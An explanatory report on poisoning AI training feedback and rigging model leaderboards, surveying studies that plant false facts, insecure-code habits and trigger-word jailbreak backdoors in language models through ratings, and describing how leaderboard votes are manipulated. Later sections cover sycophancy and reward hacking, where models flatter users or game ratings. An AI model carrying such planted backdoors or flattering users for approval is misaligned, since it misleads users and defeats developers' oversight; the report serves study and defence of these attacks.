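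In 2017 a group from 4chan, an anonymous message board, weaponised feedback against CNN's app by leaving thousands of one-star ratings in Google's and Apple's app stores to push it down the rankings. Nothing suggests that either company trained a model on those ratings. But if a store uses ratings directly to rank apps, attackers can hurt a rival even when no model is trained on them.

Attackers also give fake praise to people they want to harm. Bursztein reports many cases in which they boosted legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get the platform to punish an innocent user. A competitor of the carpet seller could upvote the seller's product from 200 obviously fake accounts and wait for the developer to stop the chatbot from recommending it. So a developer can't assume that whoever benefits from suspicious ratings is responsible for them.

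### How 1% of the messages disabled a spam filter

Nelson and colleagues measured how much bad data it takes to ruin a filter, which the Gmail case does not show. They attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, using a public collection of real emails. In their scenario, an organisation regularly retrains one filter on everyone's mail, so each retraining is a shared update.

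SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

$$P(w) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word $w$, and $b$ is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A score near 1 suggests spam. The filter adjusts the scores of rare words slightly and combines the most informative scores to classify the whole message.

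The attacker sends emails that each contain every word in a 98,568-word English dictionary. The recipients correctly mark these emails as spam, so the filter learns that ordinary words are signs of spam.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.09. After 101 dictionary emails, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. A more common word that appeared in 100 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages would start with the same score but reach only 0.16. As with the ratings on carpet cleaners, honest data protects common words much better than rare ones.

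In the experiment, adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 ordinary ones made the filter so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on. The attack emails made up 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text. The dictionaries in 204 attack emails contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail. Limiting the length of training messages would have made the filter harder to ruin with so few emails.

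Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, in which a contractor wants to stop a customer from seeing competitors' bids. The contractor sends spam containing the competitors' names, products and employees, so that the filter learns to block messages that mention them. With 300 attack emails and a filter trained on 5,000 messages, guessing 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The test used only 20 target messages. This narrower attack is harder to notice because the rest of the customer's mail arrives more or less as usual.

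Recipients in these experiments correctly labelled the attack emails as spam. Unlike Hillel and colleagues' attacker, who could choose the rating but not write the response, this attacker wrote the emails but couldn't choose their labels. Because all the feedback was honest, this isn't strictly feedback poisoning, and a developer who looked only for dishonest raters would miss it. One sender could carry out the attack alone.

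### Rigging public votes on AI models

The best recent numbers come from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. A high rank there is valuable publicity. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January.

Outsiders can profit from the ranking too. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) lists a betting market that used Arena's leaderboard to decide who won. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* points out that a trader with no connection to a model's developer could make money by inflating the model's rank. The incentive is real, although Castle has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells protection against bots.

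Votes on Arena could also affect training. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, says that it shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve those models. If the developers also train on the votes, a rigged vote could change a model as well as its rank.

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so an attacker first has to work out which model wrote which response. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this easy. They sent models the same prompts many times and trained a simple classifier on the words in the responses. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised a target model more than 95% of the time. They then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target appears.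 In these simulations, moving a model up one place took between 126 and 1,236 votes.

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears spends most of their effort waiting for it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids the wait by voting in every comparison. Suppose the target is just behind model B, and the site shows B against model C. A vote for C lowers B's score, so the target may move ahead of B without having taken part. In the paper's simulations, a target could rise five places even if it appeared in none of the comparisons the attacker voted on. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users during the attack did little to dilute it, lowering the target by only about one place.

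*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can move a model up the rankings with a simple rule. The attacker votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models, which lowers the scores of strong models above the target. This moved some models up by 15 places. A slower method that recalculated the scores before every vote raised models by up to 20.

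In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest change that would put a different model first. They searched the full data for the votes that had the most influence on the top ranking.

| Study | Votes in the data | Change in rank | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | From 5th to 1st | 3,127, after 206,000 prompts |
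| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | From 129th to 125th | 381, after 24,000 prompts |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | Up about 10 places | 20,000 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up 2 or 3 places | Under 2,000 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up as many as 20 places | Up to 10,000 |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 57,477 | A new model in 1st place | 9 added, or 3 reversed |

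These numbers differ so much partly because the studies counted different votes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues counted only votes on the target, while both Min and colleagues and Fleisig and colleagues counted votes on any pair of models. The nine added votes are a best case for the attacker, who would have to know the full data and choose which models to compare. The top two models were also nearly tied. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the overtaking model to lead by more than the statistical uncertainty, they needed 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

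Larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate, but Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed grows only in rough proportion to the number already cast. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so gaining two or three places there might take around 100,000.

A new model's score is easier to manipulate because it is based on few votes. Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes, though it usually waits for more. Suppose a new model has won 500 of 1,000 comparisons with equally strong opponents, and 200 fake accounts each vote for it once. On Arena's scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, the model's score rises by 400 × log₁₀(700/500), or about 58 points. The same 200 votes would add only about 1.4 points to the score of a model that had won 25,000 of 50,000 comparisons.

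The cost of a fake-account attack depends mainly on how many actions the site allows per account. If the limit is *m*, an attack of *N* actions needs *N*/*m* accounts, rounded up. Without a limit, one account would be enough, and the main cost would be building the classifier, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues put at $440. With a hypothetical limit of 100 prompts per account, the move from 5th to 1st place would take 2,060 accounts.

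All of these studies ran their attacks on copies of past votes, so they don't show how many dishonest votes would have got past Arena's real defences. In January 2025, Arena knew of no attempts to rig its leaderboard. An anonymous forum poster later claimed to have rigged it and made at least $10,000 betting on the result. Arena replied that its defences filter out such votes. Nobody appears to have confirmed either account.

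*Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) shows that leaderboards for image generators face the same attack. Careless voters can distort a ranking too. The paper cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model's rank can shift by up to five places if 10% of the votes are dishonest or merely of low quality. The size of a shift therefore can't show whether anybody intended it.

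### When a campaign becomes an attack

Fake accounts make an attack easier and give one person an unfair share of influence, but a group of real people can do the same damage without them. False identity therefore doesn't reliably separate an attack from a campaign. Suppose the carpet seller has 200 employees and tells them all to upvote answers that recommend the product. Each employee is a real person with one account, but the reward model learns exactly what it would have learned from 200 fake accounts.

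Coordination doesn't reliably indicate abuse either. Speakers of a small language might organise to rate a chatbot's clumsy answers in that language, and the developer should welcome their effort to change the model. Their intent to change it also doesn't distinguish them from attackers, because anyone who rates an answer presumably hopes the rating will have some effect.

A better test is whether a rating is honest, meaning that it reflects what the rater thinks of that response. Employees who upvote an answer because their boss told them to are rating dishonestly. An employee who really believes the company's product is best is rating honestly, though the developer would want to know who employs them. The people who gave CNN's app one star probably did dislike CNN, but their ratings were dishonest as ratings of an app.

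The test is harder to apply to matters of taste. Suppose fans of short answers agree to mark down every long one. Those who dislike all long answers would be giving honest feedback, only in large quantities. Others might believe that some questions need a long answer and mark it down anyway, which would make their ratings dishonest. Both groups would produce the same data.

Honest ratings can still teach a model something false. If 200 people sincerely but wrongly believed that a cleaning product was safe for wool, and encouraged each other to rate answers about it, they would outvote the 50 well-informed raters just as the seller did. Calling this an attack would be unfair, but the developer would still have to correct the answer. The raters' motives wouldn't show which product is safe, so the developer would have to find that out. Coordinated raters might also be right. If a minority campaigned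 against a common error, a developer who discarded its ratings because they arrived together would keep the error.

People can also mislead a developer with votes that are all honest. Fleisig and colleagues simulated voters who always preferred the better response but chose prompts that suited one model. By adding comparisons in Hungarian, they moved the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. The votes were accurate, but the prompts did not represent what Arena's visitors usually ask. Fleisig and colleagues also raised some models by up to 15 places by adding fake candidates, which were copies of other models that the promoted model did especially well against. This required no new prompts or voters.

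Developers can also mislead voters. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to Arena's voters, and it came second. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the version the public would get. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the model that voters had honestly rated.

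A campaign therefore becomes an attack when its participants deceive the developer about their opinions, their number or what they would normally ask. This definition covers the employees and the Hungarian prompts, but not the speakers of a small language or the people who are sincerely wrong about wool. It is hard to enforce because a developer sees accounts, prompts and votes but not opinions. If one person opens two hundred accounts in a week, the accounts may share an internet address or a pattern of activity, but two hundred employees following their boss's instruction may have nothing visible in common except their votes.

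## Poisoning a language model through the rating buttons

The carpet seller can't write the chatbot's answers, so if the chatbot never recommends the seller's product, the seller has no recommendation to upvote. Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM solved this problem using only prompts and ratings.

### Making the unwanted answer appear

The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model about as likely to give a false answer as the true one, and upvotes the false answer whenever it appears. In the training data, each upvote looks like a user approving of an answer the model wrote.

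The attack is most effective when the model already gives the false answer half the time. If the model gives the false answer with probability *p* and the true answer otherwise, the attacker can upvote the false answer in a fraction *p* of attempts. Training on that upvote raises the model's score for the false answer by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, since an answer that the model already gives nearly every time has little room to become more likely. The average effect of one attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. The effect is about 13 times smaller when *p* is 2%, because the attacker rarely gets a false answer to upvote, and when *p* is 98%, because each upvote barely changes the model.

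Hillel and colleagues found it easy to get close to an even chance of the false answer with prompts of this kind. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the false answer 47% of the time, Zephyr 7B 68%, and GPT-5, a much more capable commercial model, 43%.

Training a model this way on one odd prompt changes weights that affect its response to every prompt, so a statement that becomes more likely in one context also becomes somewhat more likely in similar ones. This effect should be stronger when the attacker's prompt is closer to an ordinary question. Hillel and colleagues tried two versions of the attack on an invented fact. The model later chose the false statement 65% of the time when the prompts were closer to the ordinary question, compared with 51% for the other version.

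That comparison supports the explanation, which Hillel and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. The model might also have picked up a more general habit, such as preferring any confident claim to a denial. Asking it about another invented thing that nobody had rated would help distinguish these explanations.

### What 200 dishonest ratings changed

Most of the experiments used Zephyr 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Each standard training set had 2,000 rated examples, of which 1,800 came from a public dataset of ordinary requests. Hillel and colleagues used a program to generate the other 200, which imitated the history of one dishonest user. For InstructGPT, OpenAI accepted up to 200 prompts per user ID, so a cap at that level would have allowed all 200 of the attacker's examples.

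The researchers trained the model with KTO, which learns from ratings of individual responses, and tried to plant three things in it. The first was a belief in an invented African animal called a "wag". The second was false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The third was a habit of writing code that doesn't check whether it has connected to the genuine server, which would let a criminal intercept the data.

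In most tests, the model chose between a healthy answer and a poisoned one. In others, it answered an open question, and GPT-4o judged whether the planted content appeared in its answer.

| Planted behaviour | Test | Poisoned examples | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Choice of two | 200 of 2,000 | 51% to 65% (5% before) |
| False financial news | Choice of two | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% (34% before) |
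| Insecure code | Choice of two | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open request | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Invented animal or false news | Open question | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Rarely |
| Invented facts | Open question | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | Choice of two | 200 of 2,000 | 11% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | Open question | 200 of 2,000 | 5% |

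After the rise from 5% to 51%, a model that had been nearly always right was no more accurate than random guessing, which would pick the false one of two statements half the time. The results of 65% and 80.7% show a real preference for the falsehood, although the model already chose the false financial news about a third of the time before the attack.

The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general ability across many academic subjects, stayed at around 60%. A developer who ran only general tests before a release would have missed the attack. So would one who watched the overall rate of thumbs-ups, since few users ask about any one planted fact.

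Open-ended questions are the more realistic test, because people seldom offer a chatbot two answers to choose from. The invented facts mostly failed to appear in this test. When Hillel and colleagues used training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples and poisoned 10% to 40% of them, the model reverted to its pre-attack answers. In an experiment they call preliminary, they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. No single user could plausibly supply half of a large developer's feedback.

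The attack is weak in large part because the attacker cannot write training examples. When Hillel and colleagues put the plain question and the false answer directly into the training data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples, the model gave the falsehood in 93% of open answers and chose it in 97% of the two-way tests. So preference tuning can teach a model new facts, but an account holder has to teach them through an unusual prompt, and most of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary questions.

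Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open answers after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model do more of something it already does occasionally than to teach it a new fact. Programmers do sometimes switch off the security check, so the model had presumably been trained on plenty of such code before the attack. If this is right, the carpet seller has a better chance of success than someone who wants a chatbot to treat wags as real, because recommending one existing product over another only requires the model to shift between answers it might give anyway.

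### Why DPO gave weaker results

Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. They describe the effect as comparable to KTO's, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 51% and not much above the original 5%. The experiment shows that the attack isn't completely specific to KTO, but not that the two methods are equally easy to poison.

A possible reason comes from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which describes two models trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Both models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly. The share of poisoned pairs in which they assigned the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for the other. Yet when the models wrote answers to new prompts, the attacker's behaviour appeared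 in only 30% and 7% of the answers, respectively.

DPO trains a model to favour one response over another, but the model can do that without being likely to write either. Suppose a false answer has a starting probability of 0.01% and the true answer it is paired with has one of 10%. Training raises the false answer to 1% and lowers the true one to 0.1%. The false answer is now ten times as likely as the true one, but 99% of the time the model will still write something other than the false answer, perhaps the true answer in different words.

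This is limited reassurance for developers who use thumbs-up buttons, because DPO can't learn from single ratings, and KTO, which can, was easier to poison in these tests.

### Attackers who can edit the data

A dishonest annotator, or someone who gets access to the stored data, can do more than an account holder. Researchers studied these attackers first, and many examined backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

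In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two responses as better. The annotator wants the model to refuse such requests unless they contain the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public dataset from Anthropic and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

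The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version scored the harmless response higher in 73% of test cases. After Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, that share fell to about 42% when the secret word was present. Its accuracy without the word didn't change, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

Changing the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. The backdoor worked reliably only with around 5% of the comparisons poisoned, or roughly 2,100. A narrower backdoor, for requests about murder, needed 3%. During reinforcement learning, the annotator no longer labels anything, and the reward model's corrupted scores matter only if the language model happens to write something harmful. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, even though they assumed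 that nobody was checking the labels.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) let the attacker rewrite the preferred responses as well. In 3% of the examples, they inserted a name such as Tesla or Starbucks into the preferred response and added the question "What do you think?" to the prompt as a trigger. They trained 22 models on the data with DPO. With the trigger present, mentions of the inserted names rose by an average of less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and 82 points in the most vulnerable one. Larger models weren't reliably safer, as vulnerability grew with size in the Qwen 2.5 family but shrank in the Yi 1.5 family.

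The effect depended heavily on the trigger. Mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 8B rose by 6 points when the trigger was "What do you think?" and by 97 when it was an odd word in capitals that doesn't fit into a normal conversation. An odd word works for an attacker who wants a secret way into the model, but not for the carpet seller, whose customers would never type it.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share, *r*, and found that the logarithm of the frequency of the planted name, *f*, rose roughly in a straight line. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, they fitted

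$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

They take this relationship as a warning that even a small amount of poisoned data can change a model dramatically. For this model, however, the formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poisoning, 0.25% when 1% of the data is poisoned, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Poisoning 1% of the data therefore has very little effect, and most of the increase comes between 3% and 5%. Other models and names had different slopes.

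### Flipping labels that already exist

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who can only reverse existing labels, so that the losing response in a pair becomes the winner. They asked how few labels would have to be flipped to produce a model of the attacker's choice.

Flipping a label in DPO removes a push of strength σ(−*m*) towards the honest winner and adds a push of strength σ(*m*) away from it. The two strengths always add up to 1, as 0.20 and 0.80 do in the wine stain example.

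In the simplified models that Yang and colleagues analysed, each flip therefore has a fixed effect, however far training has progressed. The attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip in advance and look for a small set that adds up to the desired change. Yang and colleagues also proved a minimum for the number of flips:

$$\text{flips} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert - \varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

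Here $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ measures how strongly the original training objective, including the honest data, would pull the model away from the attacker's target. $\varepsilon$ is how far short of a perfect result the attacker is willing to fall, and $\beta$ is the usual DPO parameter. The attacker has to flip more labels when the honest data pulls harder against the target. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

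The researchers tested two search methods on a public dataset of human preferences. In a set of 50 comparisons, both methods found exactly the seven label flips that the researchers had chosen as a solution, and the faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond. The tests favoured the attacker, because the flips made up 14% of the labels, a solution existed by design, and the attacker knew the entire dataset. The trained model was also much simpler than a language model. The danger comes mainly from insiders and intruders, since account holders can't reverse other people's ratings.

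### Does the number or the share matter?

A developer with ten million ratings needs to know whether an attacker must supply 200 of them or 10%. One person could submit 200 ratings in a few evenings, but 10% would be a million.

In Hillel and colleagues' experiments with false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and only weakly on the number of ordinary ones. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack.

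The largest study of this question, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), examined web text and example answers rather than ratings. It trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase so that the models would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

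Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned models on example answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Theory seems to suggest the opposite. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many invented preference pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset to produce the model the attacker wants. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the number grows in proportion to the clean data, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites it for the claim that an attacker may need a large poisoned set.

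The theorems don't quite establish that. The quantities that grow with the clean data are upper bounds, which say how many pairs are always enough for an attacker who designs them well. They don't say that fewer would fail. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

$$\hat n \;\ge\; 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\rVert-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil-\bar n$$

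The attacker needs at least $\hat n$ pairs, and this bound rises with the distance between the target model's weights, $\theta^\dagger$, and the reference model's weights, $\theta_\mu$. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the reference model, $\varepsilon'$ is the attacker's tolerance for error and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28. The number of clean pairs, $\bar n$, is subtracted, so more clean data lowers the bound, and with enough of it the bound is negative and tells us nothing. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is useful only when the target is far from the reference model or the clean dataset is small.

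### Honest ratings on the same question

The experiments and the theory are easier to reconcile when one considers how much of the honest data concerns the attacker's question. Hillel and colleagues' 10,000 ordinary examples came from a general collection of requests, and few if any would have concerned a fall in the S&P 500. The researchers suggest that such examples adjust the model in unrelated directions and so can't cancel the poisoned ones. They found that many unrelated honest ratings give little protection, but this leaves open what would happen if thousands of honest users rated answers about the same piece of news.

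In the carpet example, 200 fake ratings outweighed 50 honest ones. Another 1,000 honest ratings on the same question, split nine to one like the first 50, would bring the count to 945 for the right answer and 305 for the wrong one, putting the right answer ahead by 1.13 points. The outcome depends on the attacker's share of the ratings relevant to the question, and very little on the total size of the dataset.

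A trigger phrase is an extreme case of an obscure question. Nobody else uses the phrase, so the attacker supplies all the data on how the model should respond to it. That may be why Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean text made so little difference. Yang and colleagues' lower bound is consistent with this explanation, because it rises with the honest data that counteracts the attacker's target, and unrelated data does little to counteract it.

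Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poisoned data seems to matter more than the absolute number of poisoned examples. They compared a model trained once on data with 5% poisoned against one trained twice on data with 3% poisoned. The second model saw more poisoned examples in total, but its backdoor was weaker. This is a single comparison, and seeing the same examples twice may be less effective than seeing new ones. Their clean data also opposed the backdoor much more directly than the clean data in the other experiments, because it consisted almost entirely of harmful requests with the harmless response marked as better. In Souly and colleagues' tests with example answers, the added clean data consisted of harmless requests, while the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples.

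### When clean data makes the poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which related clean data made a planted behaviour much stronger instead of weakening the attack.

In one experiment, they told a copy of the model Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Training a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists had no visible effect, and it went on answering Michael in English. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. (Models built from the same original can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them.)

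The effect also appeared without this strange kind of transmission. In another experiment, Michael asked for the name of a bird and the answers were obsolete 19th-century names. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3 8B took on a 19th-century persona in about 8% of its answers to Michael's other questions. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names raised the rate to 72%.

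Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every training example comes from Michael, nothing ties the unusual behaviour to his name rather than to the task. Adding the same task with other names and ordinary answers leaves his name as the only explanation for the difference. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data, and unrelated instructions weakened the effect. The attacker also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With another model, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total the same reduced the rate from 77% to 8%.

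These experiments used example answers rather than ratings. If the same thing happens with ratings, honest feedback on similar questions could sharpen an attack that has a distinguishing feature, such as a brand name. It would also make dishonest ratings harder to find. A developer might train a test model on a suspicious batch alone, see no effect, and then release a model in which the same batch, mixed with everyone else's ratings, had planted a behaviour.

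### From a 7B model to a public chatbot

On GPT-5, Hillel and colleagues tested only whether the model would produce varied answers. They didn't train it on dishonest ratings, which outsiders could do only by attacking the real product through its rating buttons. Their full attack has been shown to work only on small open models. Size alone probably won't protect larger ones, since Souly and colleagues needed the same number of poisoned documents, 250, at every size they tested, and Fu and colleagues found that larger models weren't consistently more resistant. But the biggest model in either study had 32 billion parameters, and in the most capable models, facts that appear many times in the training data may be harder to change.

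Commercial training also has more stages. Hillel and colleagues trained their models directly on the ratings, whereas Meta's Love reactions influenced its chatbot only through a reward model, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Rando and Tramèr had to poison ten times as much data for a backdoor to survive reinforcement learning as they did to corrupt the reward model. None of these studies tests an attack by an account holder on a system with a reward model, which is the case that matters most for a chatbot like Meta's.

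Dishonest raters can't influence some kinds of later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule computes the reward, for example by checking whether an answer is correct, training uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. This works for questions with checkable answers, but no simple rule can determine which carpet cleaner a chatbot should recommend. Further training on clean data might also gradually remove a planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues saw one of their backdoors fade slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it, but they didn't test whether backdoors survive the full training that developers give a model before release.

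The experiments also don't include the filters that a company might use. In the simplest version of the attack, the false statement appears in the user's prompt before the model repeats it, so a developer could discard upvotes for responses that only repeat the prompt. This would probably catch a careless attacker, but it could also discard honest ratings from people who asked the model to choose between two drafts. A more careful attacker might find prompts that elicit the false answer without containing it. Hillel and colleagues say they couldn't evaluate the safeguards that commercial systems may have.

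The researchers contacted major developers about the attack, and their paper doesn't report anyone using it against a public chatbot. A successful attack would be hard to recognise from outside, because chatbots get things wrong for many other reasons and only the developer could trace a wrong answer back to the ratings behind it.

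## When honest ratings reward flattery and manipulation

A chatbot trained on user feedback can learn to give bad answers even if nobody attacks it. Suppose someone has scrubbed a wine stain on their carpet and asks the chatbot whether that was right. An answer that praises their quick thinking will probably get more thumbs-ups than one that explains that scrubbing spreads the stain. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear when it isn't accurate or good for them.

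Feedback is biased when honest raters consistently favour something other than a good answer, such as agreement. It is gamed when the model has learned to get good ratings it doesn't deserve, for example by promising that a stain will vanish once the carpet dries, which the user can't check before rating. Gaming is a form of reward hacking (earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend), which Cursor and Meta have both seen in their products. Biased and gamed feedback both come from honest raters, unlike poisoned feedback such as the carpet seller's.

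A developer can deal with poisoned feedback by finding the accounts behind it. That doesn't help with biased feedback, which comes from real customers giving their real opinions. Gamed feedback is harder to catch in advance, since ratings that were informative about an old model can become misleading as a new one learns what earns high ratings. A small group of easily swayed users can make this worse by rewarding answers that most people would rate poorly.

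### People rate agreement highly

Chatbots often give unearned praise, and users like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

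In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Thumbs-up ratings would therefore have favoured the sycophantic chatbot, even though its advice was worse.

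*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy first, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. When 200 people talked with these versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, they rated the accuracy-first version lowest. It scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version.

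The study measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so it doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, which suggests that extra flattery adds little once a model is agreeable.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

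Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such preferences make a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model. Take a prompt that states a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with it. The ideal trained model multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so its probability of agreeing is

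$$p' = \frac{p\,m_A}{p\,m_A + (1-p)\,m_C}$$

Here $m_A$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that agree with the user, and $m_C$ is the average over responses that correct the user. Sycophancy increases exactly when $m_A$ is larger than $m_C$.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing response over the correcting one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing response then scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. If all agreeing responses get the same score, and all correcting responses do too, a model that started out agreeing 30% of the time ends up agreeing 39% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, and 96% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1. Real training only approximates this calculation, but it shows how a slight preference among raters can lead a model to agree almost every time. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief to begin with would change much less.

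Raters who usually prefer agreement don't always produce a sycophantic model. When training is gentle, the direction of change depends on the average lead in points, and a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh the rest. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the responses that correct the user are slightly ahead on average points. Users who react strongly against the worst flattery can therefore offset a lot of mild approval.

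Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Preference data can thus teach a model to correct people as well as to flatter them.

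Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who believes a falsehood is likely to mark down a correction of it, whereas a separate rater may not share the belief. If the conjecture holds, thumbs-up buttons are especially prone to this bias, because the rater is nearly always the person who asked the question.

### How much flattery comes from preference tuning?

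Preference tuning may be a smaller cause of sycophancy than this account suggests. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On three benchmarks, the models had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference tuning began. They had acquired this sycophancy from general text and example conversations. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model's largest increase in agreeing with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewarded checkable answers.

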